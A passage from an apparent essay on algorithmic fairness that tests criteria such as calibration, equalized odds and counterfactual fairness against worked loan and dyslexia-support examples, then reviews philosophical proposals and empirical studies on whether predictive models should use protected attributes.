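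| Both, but the prediction more | A model predicts terrible results for a student whose learning disability has a slight effect | Fails | Fails |
| Both, and the prediction no more than the outcome | A visual impairment raises the actual and predicted risk of an accident | Fails | Passes |
| Only the outcome | A selector ignores a relevant attribute, as in affirmative action | Passes | Passes |
| Neither | A bank ignores ethnicity when predicting repayment | Passes | Passes |

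The criteria differ only on the visual impairment case. Beigang thinks counterfactual fairness seems right in so many cases because the attribute is irrelevant in the best-known examples of discrimination. When α_Y is zero, neither criterion allows the attribute to count against anyone.

The blind support model belongs in the fourth row with affirmative action, because dyslexia affects the need for support but not the prediction. Beigang finds such cases often permissible but doesn't say what the exceptions are. His criterion can't identify them by setting an upper limit on an attribute's influence, because a model that ignores dyslexia gives it no influence.

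That is how it looks in the diagram. Beigang does not apply his inequality to numbers, but the school's numbers give a less tidy result. Assume that dyslexia causes the whole difference between a 60% and a 10% chance of needing support, and that it does not affect marks. If Y means "needs support", then

α_Y = 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 and α_Ŷ = 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.

Since 0 is less than 0.50, the blind model passes. If Y means "copes without support", then

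α_Y = 0.40 − 0.90 = −0.50 and α_Ŷ = 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.

Since 0 is greater than −0.50, the blind model fails. The pupils, the model and its mistakes are the same in both calculations, which differ only in the name of the outcome.

The same problem affects one of Beigang's clearest examples of wrongful discrimination, the student whose learning disability has only a slight effect. Suppose the disability lowers the student's chance of passing from 90% to 80% but lowers the model's prediction from 90% to 30%. If Y means "fails", the effect on the prediction is 0.60 and the effect on the outcome is 0.10, so the model violates the criterion, as it should. If Y means "passes", the effects are −0.60 and −0.10, so the inequality holds and the model satisfies the criterion.

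We could fix this by adopting the convention that Y is always the result that is bad for the person to have predicted. At the school, Y would be coping without support, and at the college it would be failing the course. The blind support model would then fail, while the blind loan and college models would pass. Beigang's account of discrimination as less favourable treatment suggests such a convention, but he doesn't state one. The convention would also make the fairness of a prediction depend on how someone uses it. If the school used the same estimates to hold pupils back a year, Y would have to become "needs support", and the same model would pass.

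### Results from the worked examples

Here are the results for the bank's blind model and the school's two models. The school gives support to pupils whose estimate is above 30%. The causal rows assume that ethnicity does not affect income and that dyslexia does not affect marks.

| Criterion | Blind loan model | Blind support model | Aware support model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | Passes | Passes | Fails |
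| Statistical parity | Fails: approves 70% and 40% | Passes: selects 0% and 0% | Fails: selects 100% and 0% |
| Equalized odds | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Calibration within groups | Passes | Fails: predicts 15%, but 60% and 10% need support | Passes |
| Counterfactual fairness | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Causal relevance fairness | Passes | Depends on how Y is defined | Passes |
| Intuitive judgement | Fair | Unfair | Fair |

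The blind loan model fails equalized odds because, among people who would repay, it rejects a larger share of group 2 than of group 1. Among people who would default, it also approves 37% of group 1 but only 14% of group 2. But the model is calibrated, because its estimates of 90% and 60% are right in both groups.

At the school, statistical parity and equalized odds contradict the intuitive judgement. The blind model satisfies both because it selects nobody, so every rate being compared is zero. The aware model fails both because it offers support to all pupils with dyslexia and none of the others.

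Criteria that compare groups often permit equality in which nobody gets anything useful. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) finds a similar problem in a model of college admissions, where following several popular definitions of fairness produces a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could otherwise have admitted. One prominent definition even requires the college to give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their qualifications.

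*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* argues that a fair algorithm can violate all the usual statistical criteria except calibration, even if the groups have the same overall rate of the outcome. Suppose everyone in group 1 has an 80% chance of repaying a loan, while half of group 2 has a 95% chance and the other half 65%, so both groups repay 80% of the time. A bank that knows each applicant's exact chance and lends to those at 70% or above approves all of group 1 but only half of group 2, which violates statistical parity. Among people who would repay, it approves everyone in group 1 but only 59% in group 2, which violates equalized odds, even though the bank has the best possible estimate for every applicant.

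### Is calibration enough?

Calibration is the only criterion in the table that matches the intuitive judgement in every column without a further choice about how to define the outcome. It also explains why the two cases differ, since leaving out ethnicity doesn't distort the bank's estimates, but leaving out dyslexia makes the school's estimates far too low for people who have it.

When the college applies the same standard to admissions, its blind estimate of an 85% chance of passing fails calibration because it is wrong for both groups. Since the applicants are otherwise identical on paper, the college can correct the estimate only by using dyslexia, and then all 100 applicants with dyslexia lose their places.

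Calibration can't be used to distinguish the college from the school because it only compares predictions with how often the outcome occurs, not whether a higher prediction gains or loses someone a place. The arithmetic is the same if the outcome is reversed. A 15% chance of needing support is an 85% chance of not needing it, and the 60% and 10% rates become 40% and 90%.

Some people will accept this result. They can say the college's blind estimates are wrong, so it should correct them and then decide separately whether to admit applicants with a lower chance of passing. But someone who thinks the college may ignore dyslexia to give these applicants a chance, much as Beigang allows in affirmative action, can't also hold that every fair prediction is calibrated.

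The conflict extends to ethnicity. The blind loan model is calibrated only because repayment in the example depends on income alone. In Bakker and colleagues' American credit data, Black people fell seriously behind on payments more often than Asian people with the same race-blind score, so that score is not calibrated within groups. Calibrating it would mean using race to lower Black borrowers' scores, which the rule against using ethnicity was meant to prevent.

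A model can also be calibrated and plainly unfair. The bank that knew applicants' ethnicity but not their incomes was perfectly calibrated, because its estimate for each group matched that group's repayment rate, yet it refused 400 people in group 2 who had a 90% chance of repaying. It would be just as well calibrated if it had the incomes on file and chose not to look at them.

### Combining the criteria

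If no single criterion works, requiring several at once may not help, because many of them are incompatible when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs.

The best-known conflict is between equalized odds and predictive parity. Predictive parity applies the idea behind calibration to yes-or-no decisions. It requires that selected people have the outcome equally often in each group, and that people who are not selected do too. Let p be a group's overall rate of the outcome, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. The odds that a selected person has the outcome are

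(t / f) × p / (1 − p).

Equalized odds makes t and f the same in both groups. If p differs, the odds for selected people must also differ. At the school, p/(1 − p) is 1.5 for pupils with dyslexia and about 0.11 for the others, so with equal error rates, the odds that a selected pupil needs support would be 13.5 times as high for those with dyslexia.

*The impossibility of “fairness”* (2017) shows that the only exceptions are perfect predictors and trivial ones, which always predict yes or always predict no. The blind support model with a 30% cut-off is trivial in this sense.

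The conflict does not show that one group gets worse treatment. Suppose 190 of 300 minority applicants for a job are qualified, compared with 55 of 150 majority applicants, because other employers discriminate and leave good minority candidates without work. An aptitude test gives these results:

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who pass | 200, of whom 180 are qualified | 50, of whom 45 are qualified |
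| Applicants who fail | 100, of whom 10 are qualified | 100, of whom 10 are qualified |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 180 of 190 (95%) | 45 of 55 (82%) |

In both groups, someone who passes the test has a 90% chance of being qualified and someone who fails has a 10% chance, so the test satisfies predictive parity. It violates equalized odds because the groups have different shares of qualified people. It is hard to call the test unfair for that reason, particularly when it helps people whom other employers have wrongly turned away.

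Approximate fairness may be easier to achieve in practice. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell and Bynum, 2023) shows that if we allow small differences between groups, many models can come close to equal error rates and equal reliability of positive predictions at the same time. This holds even when the groups differ moderately in how often the outcome occurs, but the difference at the school, 60% versus 10%, is far from moderate.

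In *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, Beigang (2023) proves that counterfactual fairness, equalized odds and predictive parity are pairwise incompatible under certain conditions. Under those conditions, a counterfactually fair prediction violates both equalized odds and predictive parity.

A short argument shows why such a theorem needs conditions. Suppose that the attribute is statistically independent of all the background factors behind a prediction, and that the prediction uses nothing else. A counterfactually fair model of this kind selects the same share of each group. Now suppose the groups differ in their rates of the outcome, p. If the model also satisfied predictive parity, each group's rate of the outcome would be the same weighted average:

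P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1) · P(Ŷ = 1) + P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 0) · P(Ŷ = 0).

Every term on the right would be equal in the two groups, so their rates of the outcome would have to be equal too. That contradicts the assumption. Equalized odds runs into a similar problem, because the share of a group that the model selects is

P(Ŷ = 1) = f + (t − f) · p.

If this share and both error rates are the same in each group while p differs, then t must equal f. The model would then select people who have the outcome as often as people who don't, so its decisions would carry no information about the outcome.

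The argument depends on counterfactual fairness producing equal selection rates, which it doesn't always do. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* stresses that neither criterion implies the other, even approximately. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) identifies different causal structures in which counterfactual fairness is equivalent to statistical parity, equalized odds, or calibration.

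Counterfactual fairness and predictive parity do not always conflict, as the bank example shows. Suppose ethnicity does not affect income, and the groups' incomes differ only because of where each group happened to settle, as in the earlier mining example. The blind loan model is then counterfactually fair, even though it approves 70% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. It also satisfies predictive parity, since 90% of approved applicants and 60% of rejected applicants in each group would repay. The two criteria are compatible here because income is correlated with ethnicity but not caused by it.

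In the school case, the blind model offers support to no one, so its decisions carry no information about which pupils need it. The model is counterfactually fair if dyslexia does not affect marks, and it satisfies equalized odds because t and f are both zero. It still violates predictive parity because, among pupils who get no offer, 60% of those with dyslexia need support, compared with 10% of the rest.

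## Proposed answers to the conflict

Causal relevance fairness sets only an upper limit on how much a protected attribute may affect a prediction, so a school that ignores dyslexia can meet it. An obvious fix is to add a lower limit.

### Giving the attribute its real weight

If an attribute should count for neither more nor less than its real effect, the inequality becomes an equation:

α_Ŷ = α_Y.

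At the bank, ethnicity changes neither the chance of repayment nor the prediction, so the blind model passes. At the school, dyslexia raises the chance of needing support by 0.50 but doesn't change the blind model's estimate, so the blind model fails. The aware model passes because its estimate also rises by 0.50, from 0.10 to 0.60. It no longer matters whether the outcome is "needs support" or "copes without it", because swapping them only reverses the sign of both changes.

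*What Is Fairness?* (Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, 2022) starts from the idea behind the equation, Aristotle's view that justice means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. Who counts as equal depends on the task. For a tax rate, equals may be people with the same income, and for reading support they are presumably pupils with the same need. A pupil with a 60% chance of needing support and one with a 10% chance are unequal in this respect, but the blind model treats them as equals.

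The equation fixes only the difference between the two groups' predictions, so a model that predicted 100% for pupils with dyslexia and 50% for everyone else would satisfy it and still be wrong about both groups. Bothmann and colleagues also require each person's estimate to equal that person's true probability. They admit that nobody can check this for an individual, so testers have to compare predictions with results in as many groups as they can define.

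Accuracy and the equation can also conflict. In the earlier mining example, ethnicity predicts default without causing it. The equation therefore gives ethnicity no weight, but a bank that doesn't know where applicants live needs to use ethnicity to estimate default accurately for both groups.

The main objection is that the equation never allows an attribute to be left out in order to help people, though Beigang often permits this. The college that ignores dyslexia and admits all 1,000 applicants violates the equation, because dyslexia lowers the real chance of passing by 50 points but doesn't change the predicted chance.

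A defender can reply, as with calibration, that the college should correct its estimates and decide separately whom to admit. It could still admit the applicants with dyslexia by setting their cut-off at 40% and everyone else's at 70%. The same 1,000 people would get places, and the college would know which 100 are likely to struggle. This reply depends on judging predictions and decisions by separate standards.

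### Fair predictions and fair decisions

*On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (Beigang, 2022) argues for assessing the fairness of a prediction separately from the fairness of the decision based on it. A decision function turns the predicted probability, and possibly other facts about the person, into an action. Either the prediction or the decision function can go wrong while the other is fine.

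He imagines an employer who believes that women can't work hard and marks a female applicant down for it. Her degree and career are so much better than her male rival's that she gets the job anyway, so the result is just despite the biased belief. Another employer knows that new staff are more productive if a parent already works at the company, because they learn its ways faster. Non-Christian applicants are often the children of recent immigrants and rarely have a parent there. This employer's predictions are accurate, but if equally talented and diligent people should have equal chances, the hiring is unjust.

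Predictive fairness is the absence of systematic error about a group. Allocative fairness depends on what the decision hands out, so for each good someone has to specify which properties the decisions must track and which they must not. Beigang tests the decisions as if the predictions were perfect, so that flaws in the decision rule aren't mistaken for flaws in the predictions.

His main example has eight university applicants. The model uses only school grades, giving a 0.8 chance of success for an A or B and 0.4 for anything lower. The university admits applicants whose chance is above 0.7.

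| Dyslexia | School grade | Would succeed | Predicted chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | A | Yes | 0.8 | Admit |
| No | B | Yes | 0.8 | Admit |
| No | C | No | 0.4 | Reject |
| No | D | No | 0.4 | Reject |
| Yes | B | Yes | 0.8 | Admit |
| Yes | C | No | 0.4 | Reject |
| Yes | D | No | 0.4 | Reject |
| Yes | E | No | 0.4 | Reject |

Everyone who would succeed gets a prediction of 0.8 and everyone who would fail gets 0.4, with or without dyslexia. The predictions therefore satisfy equalized odds, which Beigang uses here as the test of bias. But the university admits two of the four applicants without dyslexia and only one of the four with it. If we think a learning difficulty should not affect anyone's chance of a place, these decisions are unfair. A better model would not help, because the university would admit the same three people even if the predictions were perfect. Beigang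 proposes changing the decision function instead, for instance by using a different cut-off for applicants with dyslexia.

This remedy is awkward to apply to his own numbers. The three rejected applicants with dyslexia all have a predicted chance of 0.4, so a cut-off low enough to admit one of them admits all three. The university would then admit all four applicants with dyslexia and two of the four without. It could instead admit only the one of these three with the C, since the decision function may also use grades, but all three would fail. Equal admission rates therefore require the university either to admit at least one person who will fail or to turn away someone who would succeed. Larger groups and finer scores would make it easier to equalise the rates with a cut-off, but the university would still have to make one of these errors as long as the groups succeed at different rates.

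Beigang deliberately leaves open which test of bias to use, and the verdict on the school depends on that choice. The blind support model satisfies equalized odds because it gives every pupil the same estimate. The decision rule also passes, because with perfect predictions a cut-off of 30% would select exactly the pupils who need support. A school that helps nobody therefore passes the tests used in the admissions example. If the test of bias is calibration, the blind support model fails and the blind loan model passes. The gap between the bank's approval rates of 70% and 40% then becomes a separate question about how a society should distribute credit.

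The separation does answer some objections to particular criteria. Suppose a university's student loans satisfy equalized odds, and one student who would have repaid turns the loan down to study elsewhere. Restoring equal rates might mean withdrawing loans from students in other groups, which is absurd. Beigang replies that equalized odds makes more sense as a limit on predictions, and the student's departure doesn't change any prediction.

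The line between predicting and deciding may not be so clean, since some philosophers assess beliefs with decision theory, as if believing were a kind of choice. Beigang answers that we don't choose our beliefs, and that believing something about an applicant doesn't give anyone a loan. A more practical worry is that somebody has to choose what the model predicts, and this choice already favours some people. A school that predicts low marks will help different pupils from one that predicts reading difficulties. Beigang can accommodate this because he counts the choice of outcome as part of allocative fairness. The employer who predicts profitability has picked an outcome that should not decide who gets a job. But he does not say which principle applies to which good.

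### Choosing the measure to suit the context

Pluralists about fairness measures accept that there is no single right measure. On one version of this view, justifying a measure takes two steps. Basic moral principles and the facts of a situation first determine which kind of equality matters there, and the right measure is then the one that best tracks it. People can agree on the measure without agreeing about morality in general. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, and a contractualist, who looks for rules that everyone could reasonably accept, may both want qualified applicants to have equal chances of a job.

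For a pluralist, the bank and school cases do not conflict, because they call for different fairness checks. Unawareness may be a sensible check at a bank that should judge people only on their creditworthiness, provided the other features do not reveal ethnicity. It is the wrong check at a school where support should go to those who need it.

The main difficulty is finding the right principle. Formal equality of opportunity requires only that selectors judge everyone on merit. Substantive equality of opportunity also requires that everyone has had a sufficient chance to acquire the merits. A graduate programme might require a difficult test on which minority applicants do worse because they can't afford the preparation. The programme selects on merit, so it satisfies the formal principle but not the substantive one. Luck egalitarianism is the stronger view that it is unfair for anyone to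 be worse off than others through no choice of their own. Nobody chooses to have dyslexia, so this principle gives the school a direct reason to make up for it.

The three principles lead to different judgments of the same loan model. The model satisfies the formal principle. It violates the substantive principle if members of group 2 have low incomes because they went to worse schools. Under luck egalitarianism, it is unfair to refuse anyone in either group whose low income is due to bad luck.

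Even when the principle is clear, no familiar measure agrees with it in every case. Suppose a law school draws its applicants from two colleges, both perfectly integrated, and only one of them offers a pre-law course. The law school admits people who passed that course. Race has no influence on who attended which college, so the rule is counterfactually fair. But students at the other college could not take the course, so the rule violates substantive equality of opportunity.

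This flexibility is also the view's weakness. Hinsch warns that if several incompatible measures are equally valid, companies can go "fairness shopping", picking whichever measure suits their commercial interests and certifying their own models as fair. A supplier could defend the blind support model by pointing out that it meets equalized odds.

A pluralist can answer that the supplier must first name the principle behind the measure, and that no plausible principle for distributing reading support is satisfied by helping nobody. This answer is convincing for the school but less so for the bank, because reasonable people disagree about whether lenders owe applicants formal or substantive equality, and a company can pick a convenient principle as easily as a convenient measure. For pluralism to work, someone other than the developer, such as a regulator, therefore has to choose the principle.

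### Doing without a list of protected attributes

Hinsch thinks the mistake is starting from a list of protected attributes. These lists contain the traits of the groups that have suffered the most discrimination, so explaining discrimination as the wrongful treatment of such groups is circular. The lists also omit traits that cause a good deal of disadvantage, such as social background and lifestyle. Modern models sort people into very specific, previously unrecognised groups, whose members can get unfair scores too. Conversely, some uses of listed traits seem acceptable. Insurers charge young drivers more because they make more claims, and few people call this unjustified age discrimination.

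In his view, the wrong is placing an unreasonable burden on people because of a trait, whatever the trait is. The burden usually depends on how many others treat them the same way. A woman rejected by one prejudiced employer can apply elsewhere, but if most employers reject her, she has few options left.

His single formal test of equal treatment is predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to be right equally often in every group, and negative predictions likewise. He used to favour equal true positive and true negative rates, as in equalized odds, but now thinks this was a mistake. Those rates group people by what they will actually do, which nobody knows when making the decision. A bank can ask how many of the applicants it refuses would have repaid, but it can't place a new applicant among "those who will repay" because that is what it is trying to find out.

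Hinsch considers an airline passenger who knows that he isn't carrying a bomb. For him, the relevant figure seems to be how often the scanner flags innocent people. Hinsch replies that security staff can't be bound by what only the passenger knows. Besides, most people who apply for a loan or a job aren't certain what the outcome will be.

The test gives the right results for both worked examples. The blind loan model passes and the blind support model fails. The aware support model predicts "does not need support" only for pupils without dyslexia, so there is nothing to compare and it passes by default.

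In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen raises a "levelling-down" objection to all such demands for parity, including predictive parity. A decision-maker can achieve equality by making things worse for the better-off group. Suppose a bank refuses 100 people in each group, and 20 of those in group 1 and 36 of those in group 2 would have repaid. The bank could equalise the error rates by refusing another 25 reliable borrowers from group 1, since 45 of 125 is also 36%, but this would hurt those 25 people and help nobody.

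Besides parity, Hinsch requires that the risk of error be reasonable in absolute terms for everyone, whatever their group, and that the burdens be proportionate to what the procedure achieves. Refusing 25 good borrowers achieves nothing. He can therefore still fault the bank, but only on the basis of these two requirements, which are harder to put into numbers than parity.

Thomsen would drop parity and judge a rule by the harm it causes. On this view, a rule that treats everyone alike but disadvantages a minority is morally bad when and because it causes harm. The blind support model is bad because it leaves 60 pupils without help they would otherwise get, regardless of how the other pupils fare. Harm is a less obvious guide when a school has a fixed number of places, because giving a place to one pupil denies it to another. Thomsen responds that the same loss can do more damage to people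 who are already vulnerable.

Hinsch similarly argues that a low credit score caused by frequent moves may barely affect a well-paid professional but seriously harm someone with a low income and little education. He therefore looks at the burden on the most disadvantaged people rather than the average burden. He doesn't think philosophy can determine how much burden is too much, and leaves that to common sense and a fair political process.

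His final requirement is that the results fit a just overall distribution. The blind loan model can predict correctly and pass his test of equal treatment even if its 40% approval rate for group 2 is part of an unjust distribution. In that case, he thinks fair procedures are not enough and governments may have to redistribute income or opportunities, which might not involve the bank at all.

### What people can do with what they get

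Under most of the answers so far, fairness depends on what people receive, such as loans, places or accurate predictions. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argue that justice should instead concern people's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do and be what they value. For example, a wheelchair user with a train ticket still can't travel if the station has no ramp. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) applies this argument to predictive systems.

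Lundgard imagines an online job platform that selects candidates for a timed test of their skills. To make selection fairer, the platform sends more tests to candidates from protected groups. Blind candidates do well when measured by the number of tests they receive. But if the test doesn't work with a screen reader, it gives them no opportunity, and sending them more of the same tests would not help.

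Similarly, the school gives every pupil the same lessons, but these are enough for 90% of pupils without dyslexia and only 40% of those with it. If it measured what its pupils are able to do, it would notice this difference.

It is less clear whether the school would also have to use the diagnosis, since a detailed reading test might be enough. The diagnosis helps when the school decides what to do next, because a pupil with dyslexia and a pupil who is still learning the language may get the same reading score and need quite different lessons. The capability argument therefore always requires the school to know what a disability prevents pupils from doing, but only sometimes requires it to know what the disability is.

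The argument applies less to the bank. A loan is also a resource, and what it makes possible varies. If sellers turn away buyers from group 2, equal mortgages will not give the two groups equal access to housing, and nobody could discover this without recording ethnicity. This is a reason to know ethnicity when studying what loans do for people, but it doesn't settle whether the estimate of repayment should depend on ethnicity.

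Lundgard, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, argues that giving disabled people extra money doesn't remove the obstacle when an employer refuses to adapt a workplace. It can also be demeaning, because it suggests that disabled people have suffered a loss that others should compensate them for.

A more serious objection is that capabilities are hard to measure in a way that outsiders can check. Anyone can compare two incomes or two error rates. Finding out what people are able to do takes much more information, some of it private, and the right questions vary from one person to the next. Lundgard offers a procedure adapted from earlier work on technology:

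1. Choose the relevant capabilities together with the people the system affects.
2. Choose indicators for each one, such as ratings, written accounts or whether someone finished a task.
3. Where it makes sense, convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Combine the results, for example by averaging them.
5. Improve the system until everyone reaches a minimum level, then raise the minimum.

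Averaging can hide a low score in one capability. A pupil who scores 0.9 for arithmetic and 0.2 for reading averages 0.55 and would clear a minimum of 0.5 while barely able to read. A separate minimum for each capability would avoid this.

Defenders of the capability approach answer the general objection by arguing that a slightly less transparent measure is worth having if it improves people's lives, and that an open, democratic process makes the result public in another way. Lundgard concedes that the process may be slow and may not end in agreement. People who have never had an opportunity may also undervalue it. These difficulties are manageable for a school that already tests its pupils' reading, but probably not for a bank with a million applicants.

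### Predicting for a world without the attribute's effects

The remaining proposal, from Bothmann and colleagues, requires predictions to be right in a "fictitious, normatively desired" world instead of the real one. In that world, the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome, directly or indirectly. A fair decision treats people according to their probabilities of the outcome there.

Nobody has data from an imaginary world, so developers approximate them by adjusting real data. Bothmann and colleagues suggest a method that keeps each person's rank within their group. In predicting reoffending, for example, a non-white defendant at the 5th percentile for prior offences among non-white people of the same age gets the number of offences at the 5th percentile among white people of that age. Developers make the same kind of adjustment to everything the attribute influences, including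 the recorded outcome, then train, test and use the model on the adjusted data.

This approach models a hypothetical world where people keep their ethnicity but it no longer makes a difference, whereas counterfactual fairness models the same person with another ethnicity in the world as it is. The predictions from this approach still satisfy counterfactual fairness, because none of their inputs depends on the attribute.

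Suppose prejudice is why only 40% of the bank's group 2 applicants have high incomes, compared with 70% in group 1. The adjustment keeps everyone's rank within group 2 and treats the top 70% as having high incomes, which adds 300 people to the 400 who actually have them. The bank now approves 700 applicants in each group. But those 300 people still have low incomes, so 180 will repay and 120 will default.

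Whether this is an improvement depends partly on who pays for the defaults. Bothmann and colleagues argue that a society may take responsibility for the effects of ethnicity instead of leaving individuals to bear them. That would be a good reason for a government to guarantee the additional loans. Without a guarantee, the bank bears part of the cost, and 120 people from the disadvantaged group are left with debts they can't repay. If group 2 has lower incomes only because of where its members happened to settle, there is no effect of ethnicity to remove, so the adjustment changes nothing.

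For a disability, the method's results range from right to absurd. On the timed college test, imagining the applicant without dyslexia restores the 10 points they lost because of it, which gives a more accurate measure of their ability. In the reading-support case, every pupil's estimate would again be 10%, and nobody would get support. A transport department that applied the method to visual impairment would give a driving licence to someone who can't see the road.

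Part of the problem also arises with other protected attributes, such as ethnicity. A training programme for people kept out of work by employers' ethnic prejudice would face it too, because nobody would need the programme in a world without that prejudice. The approach makes sense when a decision would otherwise penalise someone for the effects of an injustice, but it fails when the decision is meant to repair those effects.

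But disability adds a difficulty. A world in which ethnicity doesn't affect income would clearly be better, and a society could in principle bring it about. Dyslexia, however, would make reading slower even in a perfectly just society. Assuming that dyslexia has no effect on reading speed doesn't correct an injustice, and someone who makes decisions on that assumption may deny people help or put them in danger.

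Bothmann and colleagues can reply that people have to decide for each task which attributes to treat as protected in this way. They also recognise policies, such as affirmative action, that instead use an attribute to justify better treatment. The school could therefore say that dyslexia strengthens a pupil's claim to support. This gives the right result, but only because someone has already judged that the imaginary world is the wrong guide for this decision.

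Other researchers have proposed removing only the unjust effects of a protected attribute. Bothmann and colleagues prefer to remove all of its effects, because they think many current laws don't distinguish between fair and unfair ones. With dyslexia, removing only the unjust effects would mean separating the effects of reading slowly from those of badly designed tests and courses. Many disability scholars draw a similar line between an impairment, a limit on what someone's body or mind can do, and a disability, which arises when society excludes people with that impairment. Lundgard notes that critics consider this line untenable, because what counts as an impairment may itself depend on the society. A college still has to draw the line if it wants to know how much of the 40% pass rate to blame on its own course. The school can offer reading support without drawing that line, because the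 60 pupils need help whatever the cause.

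## What happened when real systems left attributes out

The loan and dyslexia examples use assumed values for how much a protected attribute adds to a prediction. With real data, someone has to measure this, usually by training one model with the attribute and one without, then comparing their predictions for people who were not in either model's training data.

### Predicting who will drop out of college

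Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, used the records of 93,457 on-campus students and 24,198 students on fully online degrees at a large American public university. Their models used data from a student's first autumn term to predict whether the student would not return a year later. The aware model had 58 features, including four protected attributes: gender, being the first in the family to attend college, belonging to an underrepresented ethnic minority, and high financial need. The blind model had the other 54. The researchers trained both models on earlier students and then used them to make predictions for those who entered in 2018.

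| | Aware model | Blind model |
|---|---|---|
| Online: correct predictions | 75.8% | 75.6% |
| Online: share of dropouts identified | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Campus: correct predictions | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Campus: share of dropouts identified | 54.1% | 54.1% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. With logistic regression, the blind model was slightly more accurate for online students (75.4% against 75.2%). Neither model was impressive for on-campus students, given that predicting that every student would return is right 83.1% of the time.

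Yu and colleagues found that the four attributes barely helped predict dropout, even in combination, scoring 0.006 on a scale where 0 means no help and 1 means perfect prediction. This was the main reason the blind model lost almost nothing by leaving them out. The other features also predicted gender to some extent, but hardly predicted the other three attributes. Leaving the attributes out didn't remove the differences between groups either, and on campus both models were better at spotting dropouts in some groups than in others.

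Adding the attributes shifted students slightly in the risk ranking. On campus, first-generation students fell by an average of 62 places in a list of 14,275, while other students rose by 27. Online, students with high financial need fell by 60 places out of 6,939, and those with low need rose by about 105. Groups with higher dropout rates generally moved down the list. Yu and colleagues count this as a small gain in fairness because it narrows the gaps in predicted risk, and they recommend including the attributes.

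That reading makes sense if a high-risk label is a stigma. But such a list is meant to offer support, and a student further down it is less likely to get any. On that view, the blind model very slightly favoured first-generation students. A shift of 62 places is less than half a percent of the list, so few students would notice the difference. Disability was not among the four attributes, so we can't infer from this result what happens when a college ignores dyslexia.

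### Using demographic data to check a model

In *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues recommend the opposite from much the same evidence. They would keep demographic data out of the model and use it afterwards to check whether the predictions are equally good for every group. The bank that keeps ethnicity in a separate file has the same arrangement. Commercial suppliers also disagree. BrightBytes and Infinite Campus leave demographic data out of their dropout models, while PowerSchool includes it.

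Baker and colleagues argue in part that using a protected attribute doesn't reliably improve accuracy. Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2018 that models using race predicted college grades substantially better, but later studies found no improvement, and one found that accuracy fell. Baker and colleagues suggest that the number of other features may explain some of this difference, since the studies by Yu and colleagues had far more of them. That fits the theory that the more a school knows about its students, the less their group adds to the prediction.

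A protected attribute can improve a model's predictions because the outcomes being predicted are biased. In 2013, Wolff and colleagues reported that an unnamed demographic variable improved predictions of course grades. When they presented the paper, they said the variable was race. Among students with the same assignment marks and participation, those from a disadvantaged racial group had received lower final grades. Baker and colleagues consider this a clear case of teacher bias. A model that learns the pattern predicts grades more accurately but repeats the teachers' mistake about the students.

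Baker and colleagues' main argument is about what staff can do with a prediction. An adviser who learns that a student is often absent can do something about it, but knowing that the student is Black doesn't suggest any action. Adding a demographic variable can also hide the useful information. Homelessness, for instance, makes students miss school and also harms their chances of graduating in other ways. A model that includes both variables may give most of the weight to homelessness and understate the importance of attendance. The demographic variable also stays the same after the school has helped, so the predicted risk stays high, which Baker and colleagues call "demographic destiny". Such a model may also rate a white boy from a wealthy family as low risk although he is failing his classes.

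Yu and colleagues warned that leaving these attributes out could be seen as a "colorblind" ideology that protects the status quo. Baker and colleagues answer that including them has a similar danger, because a teacher who already thinks group differences are natural will feel confirmed in that belief when race appears on the screen as a risk factor. Both worries seem to be mostly about what staff see, and a model can use an attribute without showing it to them, as with the dyslexia diagnosis.

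Disability, which Baker and colleagues include in their list of demographic variables, is a harder case. Their argument about usefulness is much weaker here because a dyslexia diagnosis helps a teacher choose the right kind of support. They also accept that using demographic data is less risky when the stakes are low or when the person concerned makes the final choice, as when software recommends a college that supports first-generation students well. A school that offers reading support and lets families decline it comes close to that exception.

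### What an ADHD diagnosis adds

Ai (2026), in *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes*, studied disability directly, though without comparing a blind model with an aware one. The data come from a national survey that followed American students from ninth grade. Of 14,600 students, 1,570 had a diagnosis of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Their average high-school grades in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were 0.67 standard deviations lower than those of other students. Ai divided this gap into three parts:

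| Source of the gap | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in background, such as sex, family circumstances and educational expectations | 0.14 | 22% |
| Effect of ADHD through courses taken and science clubs | 0.10 | 15% |
| Effect of ADHD by any other route | 0.42 | 63% |

We can use the last row to estimate the errors a blind model would make. Suppose a school predicted these grades from background and courses alone, and those features didn't help identify who has ADHD. About 11% of the students have a diagnosis, so the predictions would be roughly 0.38 standard deviations too high for them and 0.05 too low for everybody else. If the school then gave tutoring to students with low predicted grades, some students with ADHD would miss out because their predicted grades were too high.

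A real school would probably make smaller errors. Its features would give some clues about which students have a diagnosis, since 70% of diagnosed students are male, compared with 48% of the others. It would also have students' earlier marks, which must reflect many of the same difficulties and are not included in Ai's analysis.

The 0.42 estimate depends on the causal diagram being right. To explain away the estimated effect, an unmeasured factor would have to account for about 14% of the remaining variation in both diagnoses and grades, and none of the measured background factors comes close to that. "Any other route" includes trouble concentrating, but also stigma, low expectations and poor special education. A school that uses the diagnosis to find students who need tutoring doesn't have to know which of these is the cause, but an admissions office that used it to turn applicants away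 would be penalising them partly for how their schools had treated them.

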